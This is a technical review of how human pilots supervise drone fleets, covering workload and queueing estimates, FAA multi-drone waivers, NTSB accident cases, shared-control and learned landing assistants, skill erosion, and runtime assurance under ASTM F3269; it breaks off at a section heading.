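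Adams and colleagues say their results "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones make a pilot perform worse. That claim is too strong for a study of six pilots from one company, especially as the busier session always came second. The results are still useful evidence that adding drones to a highly automated delivery fleet doesn't by itself overload its pilot, at least for an hour.

An hour with regular events is also a weak test of vigilance, the ability to stay attentive when very little happens. A pilot may be more likely to miss something in the sixth hour of an uneventful shift than in the first. The low workload scores are evidence against overload, but they don't show whether pilots would stay attentive through a long, quiet shift.

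### When more drones mean more work

The usual workload software adds the same amount of work for every extra drone. ASSURE's researchers thought this was wrong for fleets that mostly fly themselves, because people can scan a large group more efficiently than they can inspect each aircraft in turn. They used a logarithm instead, and Adams and colleagues give the formula:

workload = *a* × (1 + *r* × ln *n*)

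Here *a* is the work of watching one drone, *n* is the number of drones and *r* determines how quickly the work grows. The researchers set *r* to 0.5 based on earlier projects. Watching 30 drones is then 2.7 times as much work as watching one, and watching 90 is about 3.25 times as much. Going from 30 drones to 90 therefore adds about a fifth to the workload, whereas under the old rule the workload would triple.

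Even this gentler formula gave figures that were much too high. Adams and colleagues first used it to predict average workloads of about 78 for the smaller fleets and 92 for the larger one, both well into overload, but the estimates from the pilots' sensors stayed in the normal range or below. The researchers blame the modelling tool and the lack of good workload models for this kind of job. ASSURE's earlier simulations, which covered up to 100 delivery drones, used a similar approach, so their workload figures need the same caution.

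The kind of task matters too. ASSURE compared package delivery, in which each drone makes a separate delivery, with a wildfire mission in which up to 11 drones work together to start controlled fires along a ridge. The supervisor of the fire mission had nearly twice as many distinct tasks, despite having far fewer aircraft. Many of the extra tasks involved talking to other people and coordinating drones doing different jobs.

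Talking to other people may be a large part of a supervisor's workload. Aptima's *NASA Ames March meeting continues progress to integrate unmanned aircraft systems* summarises research presented in 2025 to a NASA working group on fleets with few operators. In the operations studied, communication demands affected workload and performance more than the number of drones did. This makes the Wing result harder to generalise, because the pilots in that test didn't have to talk to launch-site staff as they would at work.

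Supervisors can save effort by letting software decide which person or aircraft should take a job. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) investigated how workload affects operators' decisions about allocating tasks, and whether trust and self-confidence play a part. Relying on the software frees up time if it allocates the work well, but an operator who trusts it may be less likely to check for poor allocations.

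Many jobs also require the pilot to deal with one aircraft at a time. In *FleetScape* (2026), six experienced drone pilots used a mixed-reality display to supervise 5, 10 and 15 drones inspecting building surfaces. They launched drones after charging, changed their routes and flew some by hand when necessary. A pilot flying one drone by hand can't give the others much attention, so fleet size matters again.

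### Fan-out and the queue for help

Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of robots that one person can keep working. The simplest estimate uses two times. Neglect time is how long a drone can work without help, and interaction time is how long the person then spends helping it:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

While one drone works alone, the supervisor can help other drones one after another. The number helped this way is neglect time ÷ interaction time. The +1 counts the first drone, which needs help again just as the supervisor finishes with the last of the others.

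If each drone needs 3 minutes of help in every 2 hours, its neglect time is 117 minutes and the fan-out is 117 ÷ 3 + 1 = 40. But helping 40 drones would take all 120 minutes, leaving the supervisor no free time. The estimate works only if the drones need help one after another on an exact schedule, which real faults don't follow.

With 20 drones, the supervisor is busy for 60 minutes in every 120. If calls for help come at random times, about half of them come while the supervisor is helping another drone and have to wait. The table gives results for different fleets, assuming that calls arrive randomly at a steady average rate and each takes exactly 3 minutes.

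| Drones | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Chance that a new call must wait | Average wait for calls that have to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 10% | 1.7 minutes |
| 10 | 25% | 25% | 2 minutes |
| 20 | 50% | 50% | 3 minutes |
| 30 | 75% | 75% | 6 minutes |
| 40 | 100% | 100% | Keeps growing |

A drone flying at 15 metres per second would travel 2.7 kilometres during a three-minute wait for a busy supervisor. Any problem that can't wait that long needs an automatic response, such as hovering or landing.

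The 3 minutes also have to include the time the supervisor needs to understand a drone they haven't looked at for an hour. If that adds one minute to each call, the fan-out falls from 40 to 30, and a supervisor with 20 drones is busy two-thirds of the time.

Drones are less likely to have to wait for help when supervisors share them. If two supervisors each look after 20 drones separately, one will sometimes be idle while the other has drones waiting. If they share all 40, the chance of a wait falls from one-half to about one-third, according to a standard queueing formula that lets the length of each call vary. The formula leaves out the work of agreeing who is dealing with which drone. Researchers write this arrangement as m:N, where m people share N aircraft. *A Remote, Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Multiple-Drone Delivery Operation*, a study in NASA's research archive, tested whether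 automation could help operators manage their workload in this kind of team.

The queueing calculation also assumes that the drones' problems are unrelated. Bad weather, a satellite-navigation fault or a software bug can affect the whole fleet at once. If all 20 drones need 3 minutes of individual help at the same moment, the last one waits 57 minutes, and many drones would run out of battery before then. A second supervisor would only cut this wait to 27 minutes. A single command for the whole fleet is far more useful if the same action is safe for every drone. Wing's pause command, for instance, prevents more drones from setting off into bad weather, but the ones already in the air still need somewhere to go.

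### Ratios the FAA has approved

Ordinary US small-drone rules bar one person from flying several drones at once, but the FAA can waive the restriction for a particular operator. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for Wing lets one remote pilot operate up to 100 drones, the highest number cited here. It doesn't cover paid deliveries beyond visual line of sight, so Wing needs a separate approval for those. An earlier *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) allowed Wing up to 50 drones for three months, only in places closed to outsiders. The pilot had to hold each drone at specific waypoints until someone saw that it was in the right place.

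Zipline's limit is much lower. Under its *Certificate of Waiver* (2025), one pilot may operate up to 10 drones and must be inside the operating area. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2026) for Enhanced Patrol, a private company in Tennessee, allows up to six.

Police forces have lower limits. A Las Vegas police pilot may fly up to four Skydio X10 drones at once, according to *Part 107 Certificate of Waiver*, a summary by the drones' manufacturer, Skydio. Skydio's *The BVLOS Revolution Continues* dates that approval to September 2025. The New York Power Authority received a similar approval in January 2026, and the FAA later approved 12 more public safety agencies, including the New York and San Francisco police.

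| Operator | Drones per pilot | Period | Some of the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing | 50 | May to August 2025 | Closed areas only |
| Wing | 100 | September 2025 to September 2029 | Visual observers; no paid carriage beyond visual line of sight |
| Zipline | 10 | November 2025 to July 2027 | Visual observers; closed areas; no paid carriage |
| Enhanced Patrol | 6 | January 2026 to January 2030 | Drones up to 3.5 pounds (1.6 kg), with parachutes |
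| Las Vegas police | 4 | Approved September 2025 | Usually up to 200 feet (61 metres) high; at most 3 miles (4.8 km) away |

The ratios count only pilots. Wing's 100-drone waiver also requires enough visual observers, people who watch the sky, to cover at least 2 miles (3.2 kilometres) around each drone in flight. A hundred drones spread over a city could need many observers in addition to the pilots.

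Using observers also lengthens the response, because they must first warn the pilot. Suppose a light aircraft flying at 60 metres per second and a drone flying at 15 are heading straight for each other. They will meet about 43 seconds after they come within 2 miles of each other. If the observer doesn't spot the aircraft until it is a mile from the drone, about 21 seconds remain to warn the pilot, choose a manoeuvre and carry it out. If the pilot and observer talk electronically, the FAA requires a continuous two-way connection, a device that the pilot can use hands-free and a backup way to communicate.

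The supervisor's options are fairly similar in the Wing, Zipline and Enhanced Patrol waivers. The drones follow preplanned routes, though the FAA allows manual flight when necessary. The ground station must show each drone's position, height, speed, battery, navigation signal and link strength, and alert the pilot if a drone leaves its geofence, loses its link or begins to perform badly. Operators must configure automatic emergency actions, and each drone needs an independent flight termination system that can bring it down safely inside the permitted area if the command system fails. The supervisor can therefore leave the first response to the aircraft in many emergencies.

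The ratios are hard to compare because the jobs differ. A supervisor who keeps half their time free can spend an average of 36 seconds every two hours on each of 100 drones, or 15 minutes on each of four. Thirty-six seconds might be enough for a delivery fleet that rarely needs individual help. A police pilot is likely to need much more time per drone to follow a person or interpret a camera picture.

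Zoldi's *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders* reports that FAA officials assess public safety applications one by one and typically limit them to about four drones per pilot. The limit depends on the automation, the demands on the pilot and the complexity of the mission. Applicants have to show that going from one drone to three doesn't make a mid-air collision or an injury on the ground more likely. That test is sensible but hard to meet with the available experiments, because so few of them measure accidents or near misses.

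### Accident investigations

On 21 December 2024, a remote pilot was in charge of a light show with 500 small drones over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, describes what happened in its *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*.

Before take-off, about five drones wouldn't accept their launch data. The crew had all 500 connected about five minutes before the show, restarted the fleet and removed two drones that still had faults. The rest appeared ready, but nobody had sent them the file with their final flight paths, and the show's position was rotated 7 degrees out of line. At 100 metres from the centre, a rotation of that size moves a drone about 12 metres sideways.

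The drones took off in uneven layers, then collided as they moved into their first picture. Many fell, and one flew towards the audience. A drone hit a child in the face and chest, causing serious injuries. A misalignment had put the geofence too close to the audience. The crew had also set the fence to 5 metres instead of the company's usual 1 metre.

After the collisions, the pilot watched the remaining drones by eye and on the ground station. He let the show continue because pausing it would have taken several steps, and he would then have had to recover the drones from wherever they had stopped. The remaining drones finished the show and landed safely. His decision may well have been right, since stopping hundreds of drones in the wrong positions could have caused more collisions.

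He might have been able to stop the show earlier, when the layers first rose unevenly, but the NTSB doesn't say how much time passed between take-off and the first collision. The best opportunity was before the launch, when nothing was moving and a check of the flight-path file and the fence would have revealed the errors. The company proposed allowing more time on site, having a senior pilot verify the preparations and giving its pilots more training.

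In NTSB case ERA24LA079, a drone operator at a construction job did not call the control tower at a nearby airport, though the operator's flight permission required a call at least 15 minutes before flying. The construction company's drone manager said the operator had also failed to check in with the supervisor on site. Either conversation would have given someone else a chance to object or pass on a warning before take-off. The NTSB cited the operator's failure in its statement of probable cause.

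Two Amazon delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, on 1 October 2025, an example of how one cause can affect several aircraft in a fleet. The drones weighed more than 80 pounds (36 kg) each, according to DroneDJ's *Amazon drone crash reignites safety, regulation questions*, so they were too heavy to count as small drones.

Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane* gives the crane operator's account. Workers put up the crane between 7.30 and 8.00 in the morning, and the first drone hit it at 9.49. The operator stopped work and was assessing the damage when the second drone struck, at about 9.58 according to the NTSB (2025). Nobody was injured.

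For almost two hours, someone could have marked the crane on a map or closed the route, and there were then about nine minutes to divert the second drone. Nine minutes is plenty if the supervisor knows that the first drone has hit something. But a supervisor who sees only that it has stopped reporting might spend that time trying to restore its link, and not think to check which other drones are heading for the same spot.

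## Combining the commands of pilot and autopilot

While a supervisor steers a drone around a crane, the autopilot may be calculating a different route. The drone can execute only one command at a time, so designers need a rule for turning the two commands into one. With switching, either the person or the software has control at any given time. With blending, the drone executes a mixture of both commands. With checking, the software tests the person's command for safety and may shorten or refuse it.

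Suppose a drone is flying towards a tree. The pilot steers left at 4 metres per second and the autopilot steers right at the same speed.

| Design | What the drone executes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Switching | The command of whoever has control | It passes the tree on one side |
| Blending in equal shares | The average of the two commands | It flies straight at the tree |
| Checking | The pilot's command, if it passes the tests | It passes on the left if there is room; otherwise it moves less far or refuses |

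### Why an average can be worse than either command

The usual blending formula is:

u = αu_h + (1 − α)u_a

The drone executes a command, u, that blends the pilot's command, u_h, with the autopilot's, u_a. The pilot's share of control, α, runs from 0 (fully automatic) to 1 (fully manual). Blending works well when the two commands are similar. If the pilot commands 2 metres per second to the right and the autopilot commands 3, an equal blend gives 2.5, and small errors in either command partly cancel out.

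In the tree example, with right counted as positive, an equal blend gives 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 4 = 0. This average is dangerous even though both commands were safe, because the safe choices lie on either side of it.

Changing α slightly doesn't help much. Suppose the tree is two seconds away and the drone has to move 3 metres sideways to miss it, which requires a sideways speed of at least 1.5 metres per second. The blended sideways speed is 4 − 8α, so the drone hits the tree for any α between about 0.31 and 0.69. To miss it, either the pilot or the autopilot needs more than about 69% of the weight, or the autopilot has to choose the same side as the pilot.

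Giving the autopilot most of the weight in the blended command makes its mistakes hard for the pilot to correct. If the pilot's weight α is 0.1 and the autopilot commands 1 metre per second towards a wall, the pilot has to command 9 metres per second in the opposite direction to keep the drone still. A blended system therefore needs a separate control that turns the assistance off.

### Letting skill set the pilot's share

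*Multidimensional Skill Training for Human Users via Shared Control*, a 2026 paper from Purdue University by Lin, Byeon and Hwang, presents a method that adjusts α to the pilot's skill. The method divides flying into five skills: hovering, turning, moving sideways or forwards, changing height and slowing to a stop. One neural network identifies which skill the pilot is using. Another scores that skill from 0 to 1 by comparing the pilot's flying with examples from experts and novices.

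A score of up to 0.3 sets α to 0.1, a score of up to 0.7 sets it to 0.5, and anything higher gives the pilot full control. A pilot who hovers well but stops badly therefore gets more help with stopping. Lin and colleagues chose three fixed levels because earlier research had found that a continuously changing share can confuse pilots. But the steps are large, so a pilot whose score rises from 0.69 to 0.71 gets twice as much authority, and the same stick movement may have a much bigger effect.

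The team compared scoring each skill separately with using a single overall score and with giving no assistance. The errors below measure how far the drone strayed from its intended path, and the share of assistance is the average of 1 − α.

| Skill | Error without help | Error with one score | Error with separate scores | Assistance with one score | Assistance with separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
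| Hovering | 1.72 | 1.53 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Turning | 1.84 | 1.01 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Moving sideways or forwards | 1.70 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Changing height | 3.11 | 3.12 | 1.92 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Slowing to a stop | 2.59 | 1.47 | 1.12 | 0.31 | 0.49 |

Separate scores gave the lowest error every time, but in four of the five skills they also gave the autopilot a larger share of control, so some of the improvement may come from more automation. Hovering is the fairest comparison because the average assistance was the same. Its error still fell by about a third, but the results varied so much between runs that the difference is only suggestive.

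The "pilots" were not people but computer-generated commands with added noise and delay, which can't learn, become frustrated or start to rely on the autopilot. In another simulation, the assistance fell as the pilots' skill rose on the two harder courses. On the easiest course, the software couldn't distinguish experts from novices, so the assistance hardly changed and a good pilot could be left with about half the control.

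### Assistants that infer the pilot's goal

An autopilot that knew where the pilot wanted to go could pass a tree on the same side the pilot would choose. Asking the pilot takes time, so several research teams have trained assistants to infer the goal from stick movements.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoided averaging altogether. Their assistant is a neural network that estimates how well each possible action will turn out, given the state of the aircraft and what the pilot is pressing. It rules out the poor actions, then executes whichever remaining action is closest to the pilot's. An action is good enough if:

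value of the action ≥ (1 − tolerance) × value of the best action

Action values are measured from the worst action, which counts as zero. If there is a tree straight ahead, and going right is worth 10, left 9 and straight 0, a tolerance of 0.2 sets the threshold at 8. Left and right both pass, so the drone goes left if the pilot steers left, but goes around the tree if the pilot steers straight at it.

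This assistant isn't given the pilot's goal. During training it receives one reward for generally sensible flying and another for landing successfully, and it can earn the second reliably only by using the pilot's inputs as a clue to the goal. Twelve people tested it in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags that the assistant can't see. All of them landed successfully more often and crashed less often with its help.

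Four people then flew a real quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. They had only the view from the drone and had to land it on a pad with its camera pointing at one of four objects. The assistant knew where the pad was but not which object the pilot had to film. Pilots rarely reached the pad alone but did so consistently with the assistant. Reddy and colleagues describe this evidence as mainly anecdotal because the group was small.

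The drone test also used extreme values for the tolerance: 1, which makes every action acceptable, whenever the pilot pressed a key, and 0 when the pilot pressed nothing. Under the formula, the drone then did either exactly what the pilot commanded or exactly what the assistant rated best, so control switched rapidly between them more than it blended their commands. The pilots tended to turn the camera first and then let the assistant fly to the pad.

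Backman, Kulić and Chung (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings*, went back to averaging, giving equal weight to the commands of the pilot and a learned policy. The policy uses images from two downward-facing depth cameras, the drone's motion and the pilot's recent commands. It has to infer which of several platforms the pilot is aiming for without being given their locations.

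The team trained the assistant entirely in simulation, with artificial pilots that differed in how accurately they estimated the drone's position, how readily they followed the assistant, how sharply they moved the sticks and how fast they tended to fly. The reward favoured a gentle landing on the correct platform and penalised the assistant for departing from the pilot's command. During training, the part of the algorithm that evaluated the assistant's actions was told which platform was correct, but the assistant wasn't. When the researchers withheld that information from the evaluator too, only 55 per cent of landings were safe and on the correct platform by the end of training.

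Twenty-eight people then flew a real drone over nine platforms, each half a metre square. They stood 11 metres behind the middle one, where depth was hard to judge, and the lighting kept them from using the drone's shadow as a guide. Each made ten landings with the assistant and ten without, and half the participants started with the assistant. Their success rate rose from 51.4 per cent without the assistant to 98.2 per cent with it. The average landing error fell from 32.5 to 9.1 centimetres, and landings took about a third less time. The lowest individual success rate with the assistant was 90 per cent, compared with a highest rate of 80 per cent without it.

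Averaging worked here largely because of the assistant's timing. The assistant did little when the drone was more than 1.5 metres from the target, because the pilot could still be heading for any of several platforms. It helped more as the pilot's choice became clear, then less again in the last 30 centimetres. By the time its command differed much from the pilot's, the pilot and the assistant were usually steering towards the same platform.

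Backman and colleagues also compared their assistant with Reddy's method in simulation. The average landing error was 8 centimetres with their assistant and 33 with Reddy's method, which they had to train on the test layout because it failed to learn from randomly generated ones. The gap is large, but they ran the comparison on the task they had designed their assistant for.

The results with human pilots are strong evidence for this task, but the test conditions were convenient. Fourteen motion-capture cameras tracked the drone's position indoors, and a ground computer ran the assistant over a wireless link. Outdoors, the drone would need other sensors, and its position estimates might be much less accurate.

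### Adding signals, and staying out of the way

Participants in that study often praised the assistant for being unobtrusive, but about a fifth complained that they couldn't tell what it was doing. *From Novice to Skilled* (Backman, Kulić and Chung, 2023, revised 2025) added red and green lights to show the pilot when the drone is ready to complete a task. The assistant learned when to display them as part of the same training.

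The missions were harder because pilots had to land on some platforms and photograph others, and they could now turn the drone, so its forward direction no longer always matched theirs. Twenty-nine people flew with the assistant alone, with the lights, and with an augmented-reality headset that displayed extra information. They succeeded in about 96 per cent of tasks overall. The lights didn't improve the success rate, but they cut the time for photography tasks by about a fifth and helped participants better understand what the assistant required of them.

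Ten people came back to fly without help. They completed 16.7 per cent of landings and 54.3 per cent of photography tasks. This comparison is weaker than the one in the earlier study because the unassisted flights always came last and most participants didn't return for them.

The assistant also couldn't help much before the pilot's intention was clear. Many people lost track of which way the drone was facing and flew in the wrong direction. The automatic safety system intervened 119 times during the assisted flights, or about four times per person. It had intervened only once in the earlier study, where the drone couldn't turn.

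*Shared Autonomy with IDA* (McMahan, Peng and colleagues, 2024) deals with an unclear goal differently. Its method, interventional diffusion assistance (IDA), leaves the pilot's command alone unless the assistant's own would be better for every goal the pilot might have. With three possible landing pads, for example, the assistant doesn't interfere when the pilot steers left, because that may be right for one of them. It does step in if the drone is about to flip over, because levelling it is better whichever pad the pilot has in mind.

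The team first trained an expert policy that was given the goal. They recorded the expert's flying, removed the goal from the recordings and used them to train a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn noise into realistic examples. In use, the model adds some noise to the pilot's command and then removes it, which produces a similar command that is closer to the expert's. The system then uses the expert's estimates of future reward to choose between the two commands for each goal.

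Eight people played Lunar Lander under three conditions, without being told which was which.

| Condition | Landed at the goal | Crashed | Ran out of time | Landed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot alone | 14.0% | 85.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Diffusion assistant always active | 68.2% | 3.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| IDA | 91.7% | 8.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

IDA was much better than the always-active assistant at getting people where they wanted to go, and they felt more in control, but they crashed more than twice as often. That could be a poor trade for a real drone, which may only have to hover and try again if it runs out of time. The test also didn't use a drone, and the method needs a good simulator or some other way to estimate how each action will turn out.

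### Waiting for a pilot on a slow link

IDA always has both commands available, but over a slow command link the pilot's may arrive too late to be useful. *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control* (Tabassum and Bai, 2021) considers a drone that meets another aircraft when the round-trip delay is 0.2 to 10 seconds. If the drone and a light aircraft are closing at 75 metres per second, they get 750 metres closer during a ten-second delay.

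The software calculates how long the drone's detect-and-avoid system should wait for the pilot before acting. Roughly, if a collision is 30 seconds away and an escape takes 20, the system can wait 10 seconds, less a safety margin. The real calculation is harder because the other aircraft may turn, climb or change speed.

Tabassum and Bai therefore compute a map of waiting times in advance. At each one-second step, the drone can either wait or start to evade. The model assigns probabilities to the other aircraft's next move, for instance by treating flying straight and turning left or right at 2.5 or 5 degrees per second as equally likely. Waiting carries a bigger penalty when the aircraft are likely to pass close to each other. In flight, the drone looks up its situation on the map and waits for the time shown.

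A command that arrives within that time may still be out of date. If so, the software looks for a safe manoeuvre that respects the pilot's intention, such as a different turn from the one ordered.

Across 10,000 simulated encounters, this arrangement increased the use of pilot commands by 15.81 per cent compared with the detect-and-avoid system alone. It caused no near mid-air collisions. On average, the drone followed the pilot's preferred approach in 84 per cent of cases.

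The design assumes that someone on the ground has noticed the other aircraft and will send a sensible command. That is doubtful, because one of the six Wing pilots in the simulator study twice failed to identify an added aircraft. Waiting for a pilot who hasn't noticed anything wastes time. Waiting makes most sense when the pilot may have information the drone lacks, such as a radio message about where the other aircraft is going.

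### Flip-Team and the cost of taking over

A takeover can also fail, for instance when the autopilot rejects the mode the pilot selects, and even a successful takeover takes effort. *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) accounts for both in a mathematical model of when control should change.

Suppose the software is flying. Let *v* be the future cost that the team would save if the person were in control instead. Cost here can include straying from the route or using more energy. The person's effort in taking over costs *h*, and an attempt without the software's cooperation succeeds with probability *p*. The software can cooperate at a further cost, *a*, which makes the takeover certain. The options then compare as follows:

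| Option | Expected cost compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 |
| The person tries to take over alone | *h* − *p* × *v* |
| The person and software agree on a takeover | *h* + *a* − *v* |

The team should choose the option with the lowest cost. In one of the paper's examples, *h* is 0.35 and *a* is 0.2. Suppose *v* is 0.6. If attempts succeed 70 per cent of the time, trying alone costs 0.35 − 0.42 = −0.07 and an agreed takeover costs −0.05, so the person should try alone. If attempts succeed only 40 per cent of the time, trying alone costs 0.11, and the agreed takeover is better.

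Trying alone beats doing nothing only when *v* is at least *h* ÷ *p*. The person therefore has a reason to tolerate worse flying before acting when the takeover control is unreliable. Banik and Hovakimyan's proof doesn't directly compare an agreed takeover with doing nothing, so their published thresholds can lead to the wrong choice when *p* is low. The comparison in the table corrects this error.

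The same reasoning applies when a person is flying, except that the person keeps control unless both sides agree to change. The calculation works backwards from the end of the task, because the value of taking over now depends on who should have control later.

The model optimistically assumes that the person and the software have exactly the same goal, and that the designer knows how likely a takeover is to succeed. The version that is practical to compute also assumes that the person steers by a fixed formula, and it includes surprise and fatigue only if the designer builds them into the costs. Real pilots who take over after an hour of watching may fly badly for the first few seconds.

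Banik and Hovakimyan tested the model on numerical examples, including a car keeping to its lane, but not on people or drones. In the car example, Flip-Team cut the worst-case cost by almost 19 per cent compared with leaving the software in control throughout, but by only about 1 per cent compared with leaving the person in control. The 1 per cent gain could easily disappear if the human model were slightly wrong. The formulas are more useful for showing what a designer needs to measure, especially how often takeovers fail.

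### Treating a command as a request

Switching to the pilot doesn't help if the pilot has made a mistake. In *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs*, Nelson, Alrajeh and colleagues (2026) treat every human command as a request that the drone has to test first. The requests can come from speech, gestures or on-screen buttons.

The drone first pairs with one operator and turns to face them. Directions are then from the operator's point of view, so "go right" makes the drone move to its own left. This should prevent some of the confusion about heading that pilots had in Backman's later study.

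Suppose the operator says "go right". The software estimates how confident it is that it has understood, and ignores the request if its confidence is too low. It then plans a small movement, with example limits of 1 metre sideways or half a metre up or down. It checks the planned path for:

- enough clearance from the ground and obstacles
- enough distance from other drones
- acceptable speed, distance and rate of turn
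- reliable information about the drone's position, the terrain and nearby drones.

If the path is too close to an obstacle, the software shortens it until the drone would keep a safe distance. For example, if a wall is 2.6 metres away and the drone has to stay at least 2 metres from it, a request to move 1 metre towards the wall becomes a movement of 0.6 metres. If the wall is already 2 metres away, the software rejects the request. It keeps checking during the movement and, if something changes, stops the drone in a hover. The drone can then return to where it started if the way back is safe.

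The drone also has to stay within a set distance, such as 5 metres, of an anchor point. The anchor moves with each new command, so this doesn't limit how far the operator can move the drone in total. Ten successful requests to go right would take it 10 metres. The geofence and the obstacle checks have to prevent it from going too far.

In the tree example, checking has a clear advantage over blending because the software never mixes two incompatible plans. However, a shorter version of a safe manoeuvre isn't always safe, since a drone that moves only halfway out of a helicopter's path may be no better off. The confidence tests could also cause trouble in an emergency, because if the drone has lost track of its position, the software will reject requests to move just when the operator has most reason to intervene. The model suits small adjustments by someone standing nearby, but the pilot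 would still need a direct way to take over.

Nelson and colleagues have built a prototype with a simple simulated drone. It accepts all three kinds of input, and it stopped or limited movements when the researchers put obstacles in the way. They tested gesture recognition only at close range in good conditions, and the prototype doesn't yet carry out turns. The simulation also leaves out wind, satellite-navigation drift and link delay. These can make a path that looks safe unsafe, so clearances would have to be larger outdoors.

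### Does assistance erode skill and authority?

Backman's 2022 experiment gives some support to the common worry that assistance will make pilots careless and cause them to forget how to fly. As participants grew more confident in the assistant, they flew faster, descended more aggressively and lined up less carefully with the platform, and some described themselves as reckless. Their average landing error rose from 8 centimetres early in the assisted flights to 11 centimetres in the last four, whereas unassisted pilots improved with practice.

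Four of the five failed assisted landings also came in those last four flights, a rate of 4 in 112 landings compared with 1 in the previous 168. Five failures are too few to establish a trend, but their timing fits the change in behaviour. Backman and colleagues suggest that people may have been testing the assistant's limits because little was at stake. That is plausible in a laboratory, and a pilot with an expensive drone might well be more careful.

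Pilots can be careless when using the assistant and still be able to fly without it. People who flew with help first did not do significantly worse in their unassisted landings than people who started without help. But ten assisted landings are far too few to show what would happen after a year.

The later study suggests a different problem: people may not learn much from assisted flying. The ten who returned had each made 18 assisted landings and 21 assisted inspections, yet half of them couldn't land once without help. They had taken no earlier unassisted test, so this doesn't show that their skills declined. But a high success rate with an assistant is poor evidence that someone can fly alone.

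The best reply is to reduce the help as the pilot improves, as Lin and colleagues propose. The idea seems sensible and resembles ordinary flying lessons, but they tested it on simulated pilots, so they couldn't tell whether people would learn faster or keep their skills longer. A drawback is that an expert with full control gets no protection from a rare mistake until the score drops, and the software needs about three seconds of flight data to identify the skill in use. For everyday work rather than training, a safety check that stays on for everyone may be better.

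Some participants in the 2022 study also complained about losing control. Eighteen per cent disliked how the assistant landed automatically near the platform, and some wanted to adjust the position first or keep control of the throttle. About half agreed that flying without help gave them more freedom, but 85 per cent preferred to land with the assistant. Many people seem willing to give up some control for a much better result, at least when someone else has chosen the goal.

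IDA interferes less, and its players felt more in control. The lights in the later drone study make the assistant's behaviour easier to predict. Neither lets the pilot overrule the assistant if it is wrong. For that, the pilot needs a switch that immediately sets α to 1, and enough skill to fly the drone afterwards.

How much manual flying skill pilots need depends on what the operator expects to happen when the assistance fails. Backman's 2022 assistant relies on cameras, a wireless link and an accurate position, and a fault in any of them could leave a novice to land without help. An operator who expects pilots to land manually after a fault should have them practise regularly without the assistant. If the drone can land itself safely using separate equipment, losing manual skills matters much less. Pilots who don't use a joystick, such as Wing's, need to practise deciding when to pause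 a fleet or order a landing.

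## Automatic backups that override a learned controller

A supervisor who needs six seconds to respond cannot stop a drone from hitting a wall two seconds away. If the software flying the drone makes a mistake in that time, other software on board has to correct it. This need is greater with learned policies because they are hard to predict in unfamiliar situations. The usual solution is runtime assurance, in which a trusted monitor checks an untrusted controller during flight and switches to a trusted backup while there is still time for the backup to work.

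### Switching early enough

Suppose a learned policy, the untrusted controller, is flying a multicopter between buildings. A monitor measures the drone's speed and its distance from the nearest obstacle ahead. The backup is a short program that brakes and hovers. The switching rule could be:

switch if distance ≤ speed² ÷ (2 × braking) + speed × delay + margin

If a drone is flying at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, then with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a 2-metre margin, the monitor switches to the backup 14 metres from the obstacle. At 5 metres per second, it switches at 5.5 metres.

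The monitor leaves the policy in control only at speeds and distances from which the backup can still save the drone. Engineers don't have to prove anything about how the policy flies within this set of states, but they do have to show that the backup works from every state in it, including those at the edge. A monitor that waited until the drone was 5 metres from the wall at 10 metres per second would detect the danger too late to prevent the crash.

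In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace this design to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues named in 1998. Simplex combines two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other (Crenshaw, 2008). In 2001, the computer scientist Lui Sha called the principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and applied it to aircraft.

Simplex originally needed a proof, before the flight, that the backup was safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation, so engineers can use backups too complicated to verify in advance. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) add a second trigger for the backup, based on an uncertainty monitor, to help with some physical failures as well as software faults.

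### What ASTM F3269 asks for

The standards organisation ASTM first published a runtime assurance practice for unmanned aircraft in 2017. The current edition, F3269-21, is titled *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It covers any function that hasn't gone through accepted aviation assurance, such as a neural network or an off-the-shelf part.

The designer must supply a safety monitor, a switch, at least one backup and an input manager, which checks sensor data before the other parts use it. The designer must also set two limits. Crossing the inner limit activates the backup, and crossing the outer one means the system has failed. The distance between them must allow for every delay from the first sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

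The standard defines coverage as the overlap between two sets:

coverage = states where a monitor works ∩ states where a backup works

For example, if the monitor's camera works only in daylight and the backup can hold position only in winds below 10 metres per second, the coverage is daylight flight in winds below that speed. The standard forbids relying on the system outside its coverage, so an operator who wants to fly at night needs another monitor.

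Exactly one source must command the aircraft at any time, to avoid the kind of conflict that crashed a simulated drone in Chambers's tests. Switching between sources must not cause a harmful jolt. The designer must also include a way to detect failures in the monitor, switch and backup.

ASTM recommends but doesn't require an acceptable rate of false alarms and protection against rapid switching back and forth. It leaves the rate to the designer. It also warns against using runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed main controller.

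The trusted parts can be expensive to develop. Nagarajan and colleagues, who describe the thinking behind the 2021 revision, say these parts need the level of assurance that the untrusted function's job requires. If a navigation error could kill someone, engineers have to develop the monitor and backup to the standard for life-critical software. The approach saves money because engineers apply that standard to a small braking program instead of a large neural network, though regulators still have to accept the argument.

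### One gatekeeper decision

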